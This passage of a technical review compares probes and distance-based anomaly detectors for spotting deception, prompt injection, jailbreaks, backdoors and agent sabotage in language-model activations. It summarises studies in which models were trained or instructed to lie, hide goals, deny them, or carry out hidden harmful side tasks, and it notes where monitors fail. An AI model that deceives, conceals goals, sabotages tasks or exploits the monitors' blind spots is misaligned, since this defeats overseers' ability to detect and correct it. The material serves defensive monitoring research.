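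Anthropic cautioned that its training method may have made this signal so strong. Backdoor training repeatedly trains a model to behave in two very different ways depending on one cue, and a model that became deceptive in some other way might have no comparable feature. A similar probe averaged only 0.64 on the quirky version of Mistral.

The two texts were also a poor contrast because they differed in their last word and in whether the answer was true, as well as in what they implied about the model. The last word cannot be the whole explanation, because "Are you doing something dangerous?" worked just as well with "yes" as the suspicious answer. But pairs that contrasted a plain truth with a plain falsehood did almost as well, so a feature this strong can be found with a rough direction, even one from a contrast that doesn't concern danger.

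Studies from 2026 suggest that when the feature is weaker, a probe tends to work on new data if its labelled examples differ only in the property it should detect. If something else also predicts the label, the probe may learn that instead, and it will fail on data where that other signal no longer predicts the label.

### Probes that respond to an instruction to deceive

Researchers had reported AUROCs above 0.96 for earlier deception probes, which typically used contrast pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions, statements, layer and choice of tokens.

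The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The layer accounted for 2.7%, the statements for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the wording accounted for 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues compared only three layers of Gemma, so the low figure for the layer does not mean that any layer would work.

They then tested probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses that Gemma itself had written. The candidates included probes for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure.

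| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 | – |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on validation data | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The last row is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the probe for each dataset using the probes' results on that same dataset. Some of the gain therefore comes from chance differences among the 16 candidates. When they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so which probe does best on a dataset depends on more than luck.

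Knowing the type of deception in advance helped less consistently. On artificial datasets built around each type, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. Even the best performance is too low for most monitoring. If scores were Gaussian, a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 would catch about 13% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate.

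Probes trained on part of each dataset reached at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten cases, which suggests that the activations contained the information needed for detection. However, such probes can also exploit quirks of the dataset.

The standard probe did worst on a set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe. Its AUROC was 0.374, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the prompt told Gemma to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. Gemma answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls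 for a lie. The standard probe also flagged harmless fiction.

These contrast pairs keep the statement fixed, so they isolate the instruction well, but an instruction to deceive is only a proxy for deception.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) had Gemma 3 models of four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, answer 1,000 factual questions twice, first under instructions to answer honestly and then under instructions to give false answers. Probes on the last token of the response distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model.

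However, between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers may have been correct, because the models did not always manage to lie. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 1.000 on confirmed lies and 0.998 on the remaining answers. It was detecting the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model followed it. Kumar notes that this could still be useful for detecting intent.

### A change of style, or of layer

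Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a formal academic. Each style had both honest and deceptive answers. The probes had been trained only on answers in a plain style.

| Parameters | AUROC, plain answers | AUROC, average over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 1.000 | 0.609 |
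| 27 billion | 0.993 | 0.485 |

According to Kumar, the probes relied on surface differences between honest and deceptive answers, and larger models follow a style instruction so fully that these differences disappear. The differences cannot have been mainly in vocabulary, because a word-count classifier had an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.56 on the plain answers.

To repair the probes, Kumar added training examples in four of the styles and tested on the other four. The AUROC on these unseen styles rose to 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. He concludes that narrow training data largely caused the fragility and entirely explains why the largest model had done worst.

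The results do not show that training data explains the whole difference between the models. The second experiment used layer 34 of the largest model, while the first used layer 27. The table compares the average AUROC on the same four unseen styles.

| Parameters | First experiment | Second experiment, plain training data | Second experiment, with four styles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
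| 27 billion | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

On the largest model, most of the recovery came before Kumar added any styles, probably because of the change of layer. Adding styles then closed about three-quarters of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Varied training data helped, but the choice of layer mattered more here than in Natarajan and colleagues' comparison.

The extra styles added training examples in which the old surface cues no longer predicted the label, as the explanation requires. They could not help the probe distinguish deception from an instruction to deceive, because the two still went together in every training example.

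Kumar's probes also transferred badly between kinds of deception. On the largest model, a probe trained on the factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on examples from MASK, so reversing its scores would have given 0.853. A probe trained on MASK had an AUROC of 1.00.

### When the true answer is also the expected one

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can produce an AUROC far below 0.5. A score that low therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

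In his experiment, a system prompt gives the model a secret bit. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite value.

| User | Secret bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the last two columns are identical. An engineer may train a probe on only these cases to detect the truth, but the labels fit the expected answer equally well. The columns are opposites for rivals, so a probe that tracks the expected answer ranks those cases in reverse when it is used to detect the truth. If its AUROC on rival cases is $a$ for the truth, it is exactly $1-a$ for the expected answer.

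Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game with reinforcement learning, after which the model answered every rival falsely. The model replied with one of two letters whose meanings changed from case to case, so a probe could not succeed just by predicting the next letter. At the last layer, truth probes trained only on ally cases averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival cases across three training runs. Probes trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 in every run.

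Reversing the first probe's scores would have made it almost perfect, but a developer who had seen only honest answers would not know to do this. Reversing the scores would also have been a mistake on two other models, which gave all rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. The ally-only probes on those models already had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the two labels, because the mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples. The mixed probes may also have detected a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt stated it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe on Gemma did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which counts against simple copying. However, no model in that version reliably deceived rivals.

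Testing on more honest cases would not have exposed the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions to deceive rivals and compared two probes trained only on ally cases. One was trained from scratch for each instruction, while the other was trained once and reused. For one instruction, both classified new ally cases perfectly, but on rival cases the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the reused probe had 0.986.

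Training on deceptive cases fixes this only if a developer has correctly labelled ones. Probing an earlier layer may partly substitute for them. Where Jayabahu plots every layer of a model whose last-layer probes failed, the ally-only probes also reached 1.000 at some earlier layer. This agrees with Mallen and colleagues' finding that middle-layer probes usually tracked the correct answer even when a quirky model was about to give Bob's wrong one.

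### Prompt injections and their clean twins

For prompt injections, researchers can build a much closer contrast by running the same task with and without the attack. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, October 2026) did this with six open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters, which worked as agents in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. Each probe had to detect whether the tool output an agent had just read contained an injected instruction, even if the agent did not go on to obey it.

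Researchers usually train and test such a probe by comparing the moment of the attack with other moments in the same attacked runs. But injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer. A classifier that used only the position in the conversation and text lengths had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' scores.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. The median AUROC then fell from 0.99 to 0.87 in applications the probes had seen in training. They also built harmless look-alikes by putting an ordinary notice, such as a change of meeting time, into the same formatted block that the attacks used.

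To fix this, they added clean runs and look-alikes to the training data as matched negatives, and attacks stripped of their formatting as extra positives. The table gives medians over the six models in familiar applications. Percentages are the shares flagged at the default threshold.

| | Standard probe | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attacks against clean twins | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% |
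| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions to people flagged | 90% | 33% |
| Attacks without formatting flagged | 98% | 96% |

The repaired probe also used a different fitting procedure, which by itself raised the AUROC to 0.92 and cut the share of clean twins flagged to 59%. To isolate the effect of the data, Kale and Vishwanath kept the procedure and layer fixed and added one kind of example at a time.

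| Addition to the standard training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 96% |
| Clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

This result supports the explanation more directly than any other in these studies. Clean twins mainly removed the false alarms caused by position, and look-alikes mainly removed those caused by formatting. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions helped much less, so the benefit came from the matching and not just from having more normal examples.

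In applications that the probe had never seen, the better contrast from matched examples reduced false alarms but did not reliably improve detection. The share of clean twins flagged fell from 70% to 6%, but the share of unformatted attacks flagged also fell, from 95% to 58%. The AUROC against twins rose only from 0.90 to 0.92.

The value of the repair also depended on the threshold. Kale and Vishwanath tested how well each probe caught successful attacks, meaning those the agent obeyed. In familiar applications, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal tool outputs, the repaired probe caught 95% of these attacks and the standard probe caught 79%, but the new fitting procedure alone reached 91%. In new applications, with a threshold set on those applications' normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% and the repaired probe 74%. A threshold that strict is higher than the scores of most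 clean twins, so the shortcut causes few false alarms.

A word-based classifier trained on the same matched data separated attacks from their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.99, so recognising these attacks did not require activations. But when the threshold was set on other applications, the repaired probe caught 82% of successful attacks, while the text classifier caught 38%. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who adapt their wording to evade a probe.

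### Monitoring agents for sabotage

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to build a contrast broad enough to cover many kinds of deception in *Telling FIBS*. Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), contains 163,016 transcripts, each labelled by whether the final response includes a statement that the model has reason to believe is false.

About three-quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. For example, after an honest or deceptive answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies "yes" or "no".

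| First answer | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | True | False |
| Deceptive | False | True |

Neither the word "yes" nor an earlier lie predicts the label alone. A linear probe can succeed only if the network represents the combination of the two, as von Rütte and colleagues found for appropriate compliance and refusal. Hollinsworth and colleagues also included equal numbers of true and false examples and controlled for length and the number of messages.

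The researchers tested the probes on agents in two sets of simulated tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The agents received an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden instruction to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything it shouldn't have, filled in "no" and then "yes" as the answer, and used the difference between the probe's two scores.

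Every step from the first act of sabotage onwards counted as positive. Earlier steps in the same run counted as negative, as did all steps in honest runs. The activations could reflect the hidden instruction, which was not available to the text monitors used for comparison. With these labels, a probe that detected only the instruction would raise false alarms before the sabotage began.

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open model. The best probe also outperformed this monitor on the two other large agents, one of which was Kimi K3.

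These comparisons used thresholds set on the same normal steps that defined the false-positive rate, so they do not show how well a threshold would work on new tasks. The text monitors also did not have access to the agents' written reasoning, which might have revealed the plan. With Kimi K3 as the agent on SHADE-Arena, a monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol flagged more sabotage than any probe at a 1% false-positive rate when Hollinsworth and colleagues counted the monitor's refusals as alarms.

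Some of the best probes were not linear. One used the covariance of activations across tokens and layers, and another was a small transformer. With Kimi K3 as the agent, both had AUROCs of 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, versus 0.89 for the average of linear probes at several layers. On the other larger models, the designs' AUROCs were within 0.05 of one another, and on Nemotron-3 Ultra the linear version flagged the most sabotage steps at the 1% rate.

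FIBS is consistent with the explanation because its design removes several shortcuts, but the amount of data also mattered. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on between 3,000 and 153,000 examples, always drawn equally from the same 28 sources. Performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving as the number of examples grew, even though the contrast stayed the same.

### The same denial, true or false

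The most closely matched tests compared lies with true statements that could have identical wording. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. When two versions deny the same goal, one may be lying and the other telling the truth. In one such comparison, a probe distinguished lies from true statements with an AUROC of 0.995.

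The two versions have different weights, however, so their activations could differ for reasons unrelated to lying. The main test avoided this problem by comparing a single version's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two more. For the eighth, which had learned to underperform at mathematics, it was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour.

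A probe was not clearly necessary for this task. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each version whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". This simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight versions, while the transformer probe had 0.908.

One version promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. With that prompt, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, in its free-customer role, the model may not represent the goal as its own. An audit could therefore miss a hidden behaviour if it never creates the conditions that trigger it, even if the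 probe separates truth from lies well.

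## Choosing between a distance rule and a probe

Most of the tests described so far used either a distance rule or a probe, not both. When researchers run both on the same activations, the probe usually catches many more anomalies of the kinds in its training data. A distance rule can still back up a probe when new kinds of anomaly are likely.

### Six models, with and without unsafe labels

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* compares a linear probe with detectors designed to work without labelled unsafe examples. The researchers tested six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each response. For fitting, they used 80% of about 206,000 harmless examples per model. The anomalies came from requests for harmful content, hateful language, and attacks generated by eight algorithms.

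The researchers' own detectors start from a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which roughly 100 are active on a typical input. The simpler detector, "masked distance" in the tables below, has four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on harmless activations.
2. Sort the harmless examples into 50 to 200 groups with similar features, and compute each group's centre.
3. Keep only the features that are active most often across all the harmless examples.
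4. Find the centre nearest to a new input, and add up the absolute differences between the two over the features kept.

The idea is that similar inputs mostly activate the same features, so a distance within one group picks up less irrelevant variation. A second detector, "learned masks", learns which features to keep for each group and slightly adjusts the autoencoder to suit it. The detector's score is the error in reconstructing the activation.

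The first table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Linear probe | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Masked distance | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.914 | 0.896 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.915 | 0.917 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.919 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.904 |
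| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.762 | 0.794 |

The second gives the share of anomalies caught at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Model | Linear probe | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Masked distance | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 96.4% | 45.8% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 90.5% | 40.9% | 38.1% | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 45.8% | 63.9% | 42.9% | 58.1% |
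| GPT-oss 20B | 94.8% | 42.1% | 72.5% | 53.5% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 64.1% | 62.4% | 26.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 87.6% | 26.4% | 34.3% | 28.7% | 35.9% |

The probe's advantage looks larger in the second table than in the first. On Llama-3, its AUROC is only 0.035 higher than that of masked distance, but the probe detects twice as many anomalies.

The choice of distance rule mattered less than the choice between a distance rule and a probe. Averaged over the five larger models, the Mahalanobis distance caught 48% of anomalies, the Gaussian mixture 61% and learned masks 62%, while the probe caught 94%. The evidence that features should differ between groups is mixed. Simply keeping each group's own most frequent features lowered the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790.

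The conditions favoured both the probe and the other detectors. The probe had labelled unsafe examples, and the researchers treat its results as an upper bound for cases where the unsafe distribution is known in advance. The other detectors had harmless examples from the benchmarks that supplied the anomalies. A developer facing an unknown failure would not have such examples.

### False alarms on new harmless inputs

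The researchers then added two harmless datasets that were not in the fitting data, one of sentence-completion questions and one of ordinary requests for help. With a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar harmless inputs, masked distance flagged 12% to 92% of the new ones, depending on the model.

A single threshold for every group also fit the familiar data poorly. On Llama-3, 98 groups contained at least ten harmless examples. The threshold was above every harmless score in 71 of these groups and below the median score in seven.

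The researchers corrected the scores with a small labelled sample. For each group $c$, they replaced the score $s$ with

$$a_c s+b_c,$$

and used logistic regression to fit the two numbers. Groups with few labelled examples kept values close to those fitted on all the groups together. Unlike a single correction for every score, separate ones can change the ranking, by lowering the scores in groups where new harmless inputs collect. This worked because half the unsafe inputs fell into two to nine groups, while half the new harmless ones fell into one to three different groups.

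When 1% of the unsafe and new harmless inputs were labeled, masked distance flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless inputs. Learned masks had AUROCs of 0.976 to 0.990, slightly higher than the linear probe's 0.953 to 0.981 on the same test.

However, 1% of these datasets is about 3,100 unsafe examples and 540 harmless ones, all from the same sources as the test data. An engineer with that many labels could also train a good probe. With only about ten unsafe labels, masked distance had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.89. The researchers advise against using an unsupervised detector as a standalone replacement for a supervised one. Operators who get many false alarms may loosen the threshold and then miss real attacks.

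### Labels from other attacks

A fairer test of labels is whether they help catch an attack missing from the training data. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* includes such a test for LCF, its detector based on the changes between layers.

After scoring the change at each layer, LCF standardises the layer scores, collects them in a list $z$, and computes the Mahalanobis distance of that list from the normal ones,

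$$D=\sqrt{(z-\bar z)^{\top}P\,(z-\bar z)},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average list for normal examples and $P$ is the inverse of their covariance after Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage. LCF's 200 normal examples are enough for a covariance over 32 layer scores.

This design can detect several kinds of threat without labels. On four models, LCF flagged 92% to 100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks and every prompt injection that contained a plain-text instruction. When the injection was code hidden in a coding question, it flagged 43% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. The false-positive rate was high, at 12% to 16% in the backdoor tests and 13% to 22% in the jailbreak tests, although the threshold was set for 10%.

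The researchers trained classifiers on labeled LCF layer scores from 14 backdoored versions of Llama-3-8B, leaving out one type of attack at a time and testing on that type. With the best classifier, a small neural network, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 9.4% for LCF without labels. Labels from other backdoors helped, but much less than labels for the same kinds of anomaly did in the six-model comparison.

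More than half of LCF's 9.4% average comes from the only one of the 14 models that misbehaved even on clean prompts. Without that model, the average was 4.2%. The comparison also assumes that the classifier raised about as many false alarms as LCF. The classifier used only LCF's layer scores, so the result does not show how well a linear probe on the activations would have done.

### One Gaussian for normal states and one for malicious states

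An engineer with many labelled anomalies can fit a separate Gaussian to them. *TrajGuard* uses this approach to score activations while a model generates its response. It reduces the activations to 64 dimensions and, at each of eight layers, fits one Gaussian to activations from 8,000 harmless instructions and another to activations from 10,000 malicious ones. The score is $d_B-d_M$, where $d_B$ and $d_M$ are the squared Mahalanobis distances to the benign and malicious centres, each computed with its own Gaussian's covariance.

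This is a quadratic discriminant with one constant missing. For Gaussian densities $p_B$ and $p_M$,

$$2\ln\frac{p_M(h)}{p_B(h)}=d_B-d_M+\ln\frac{|\Sigma_B|}{|\Sigma_M|}.$$

The last term is the same for every input, so leaving it out changes the threshold but not the ranking. The paper's implementation takes the square root of each distance before subtracting. This can change the ranking, so the implementation may only approximate this rule.

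Fitting two covariances is practical here because of the reduction to 64 dimensions, which leaves at least 125 examples per dimension.

A second Gaussian may not help the detector catch new anomalies. Suppose that, along some direction, normal activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and malicious ones have mean 4. A new activation at −6 is clearly abnormal. If the malicious group also has standard deviation 1, the score is 36 − 100 = −64, and the detector treats the activation as very safe. If the malicious standard deviation is 2, the score is 36 − 25 = 11, which suggests an anomaly. Two-region scoring flags extreme activations on both sides only in directions where the malicious examples vary more than the normal ones.

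TrajGuard pauses generation after three consecutive high scores and asks a language model to judge the text. Its threshold was meant to flag at most 0.5% of harmless responses. On Vicuna-7B, blocking on the distances alone added 18.4 percentage points to the share of harmless test prompts blocked, while the full system added 1.0. Many of these prompts came from XSTest, whose harmless questions sound dangerous. TrajGuard called the judge 0.47 times per XSTest prompt and 0.06 times per ordinary instruction.

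With the judge, TrajGuard reduced the average success rate of 12 jailbreaks from 52–75% to 2–10%, depending on the model. The paper compares TrajGuard with text-based defences but not with a probe or a single Gaussian on the same activations, so it does not show how much the malicious Gaussian contributed.

### An anomaly detector on probe outputs

Another hybrid uses probes to choose what the anomaly detector measures. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three models that accept images and text.

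1. Train a linear probe at every layer to separate harmless requests from plainly harmful ones, using 100 pairs and no jailbreaks.
2. Keep the layers where the probe is at least 90% accurate on new examples, and list their estimated probabilities that an input is unsafe.
3. Train an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct these lists, using only 320 harmless inputs.
4. Use the reconstruction error on a new input as its anomaly score.

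The probes' average AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.984 on six jailbreaks absent from the training data, and the lowest for any attack was 0.880. Jailbreaks lowered the probes' estimates of harm, but on average these estimates stayed higher than those for harmless inputs.

Removing the probes and giving the autoencoder raw activations reduced performance the most. This fits the results of Mallen and colleagues, whose detector also measured anomalies in a short list of probe outputs and succeeded on quirky models.

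Liang and colleagues also replaced the autoencoder with a rule that raised an alarm if any layer's probability was unusually high. The AUROC fell to between 0.857 and 0.875. This rule is a crude way to combine layers, so the test may overstate how much the autoencoder improves on a simple average of the probes.

The design is suited to detecting a familiar kind of harm disguised in new ways. An anomaly unrelated to harmful requests, such as a wrong calculation, might not change the probe outputs at all.

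### Running both detectors side by side

A probe and a distance rule can be used independently, with the probe covering known anomalies and the distance rule covering unknown ones. As with scores from several layers, the simplest way to keep their combined false-positive rate within 1% is to divide that 1% between them.

The next table shows the loss in detection for a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on known anomalies and a distance rule with an AUROC of 0.90 on unknown ones. The calculation assumes that all scores are Gaussian with equal spread, and counts only the known anomalies the probe catches and the unknown anomalies the distance rule catches.

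| False-positive rate, probe | False-positive rate, distance rule | Known anomalies caught | Unknown anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Not used | 83% | – |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 82% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 76% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 58% | 29% |
| Not used | 1% | – | 30% |

Giving the distance rule a tenth of the allowance lowers the probe's performance by only one percentage point. Giving it a larger share makes sense only if unknown anomalies are common or very harmful.

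The two detectors partly duplicate each other, because the Mahalanobis distance includes the probe's direction. The engineer can remove this overlap by whitening the activations and subtracting the squared coordinate along the LDA direction from the squared distance. If the normal activations are Gaussian, the remainder is independent of the probe's score. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the LDA score missed the activation at (12, −1), but the remainder equals that activation's full squared distance.

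An alarm from a probe means that the input resembles known misbehaviour, which may justify blocking it. An alarm from a distance rule means only that the input is unusual, so it is better to send it to a person or a second model.

### A decision procedure

Five questions settle most of the choice.

1. What labelled anomalies exist? With none, start with a distance rule. With even a handful, train a probe as well and compare the two, since Anthropic's detector improved greatly with only ten harmful prompts. With hundreds, start with a probe.
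2. Will future anomalies resemble the labelled ones? Train the probe on all but one kind of anomaly, test it on the omitted kind, and repeat for each kind. If the distance rule catches omitted kinds that the probe misses, run both.
3. How many normal examples are there for each dimension? With fewer than one, use shrinkage, separate variances or fewer dimensions. With ten or more, a full covariance is usually reliable. A probe can work with fewer normal examples because it does not need a covariance.
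4. How varied is normal behaviour? A distance rule works best when the model does a narrow job. If new topics, languages and formats keep arriving, expect many false alarms or frequent updates to the normal profile. A probe can also fail on new data, but its training examples can teach it to ignore specific harmless differences.
5. How many false alarms are affordable? Convert that number into a false-positive rate, and compare detectors by the share of anomalies they catch at that rate. A rule that catches too few to protect the system may still be useful for choosing which inputs people should inspect.

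Results on models that nobody has trained or prompted to evade a detector do not carry over to models that somebody has.

### Two cases

Suppose a public chatbot receives a million requests a day in many languages. Its developer has 5,000 confirmed jailbreaks of a dozen kinds, 100,000 harmless requests, and enough computing power to send 1% of traffic to a second model.

The developer has labelled examples, which favours a probe, and the traffic is varied, which makes a distance rule less reliable. Estimating the covariance is not the main obstacle to using a distance rule, because the developer has about 24 harmless requests for each dimension of a 4,096-dimensional layer. The developer should test the probe on each kind of jailbreak after leaving that kind out of training. If the probe misses some of the omitted kinds, the developer could add a distance rule, allowing the probe to flag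 0.9% of harmless requests and the distance rule 0.1%. Each day, the probe would then send up to 9,000 harmless requests to the second model and the distance rule up to 1,000, plus any real attacks they flag. Jailbreaks found among the requests flagged by the distance rule would become training examples for the next probe.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent only to match invoices with payments. The agent completes 500 runs a day, and staff have checked 3,000 past runs without finding any misconduct. The company worries about a failure nobody has anticipated.

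The company would have to invent anomalies to train a probe, and these would cover only the failures staff had imagined. The task is narrow, which suits a distance rule. With one activation per run, 3,000 runs are too few to estimate a full covariance in 4,096 dimensions. The company could instead use separate variances at each layer and combine the layer scores as LCF does. It could fit the detector on 2,000 runs and set the threshold near the tenth-highest score among the other 1,000. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, staff would have five false alarms a day to inspect.

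This detector could still miss a failure that leaves the activations looking normal, just as the Mahalanobis distance usually missed Keenan and colleagues' software-engineer backdoor. The company should therefore keep checking a random sample of runs that raise no alarm. If staff confirm even a few failures, they can train a probe on them and run it alongside the distance rule.
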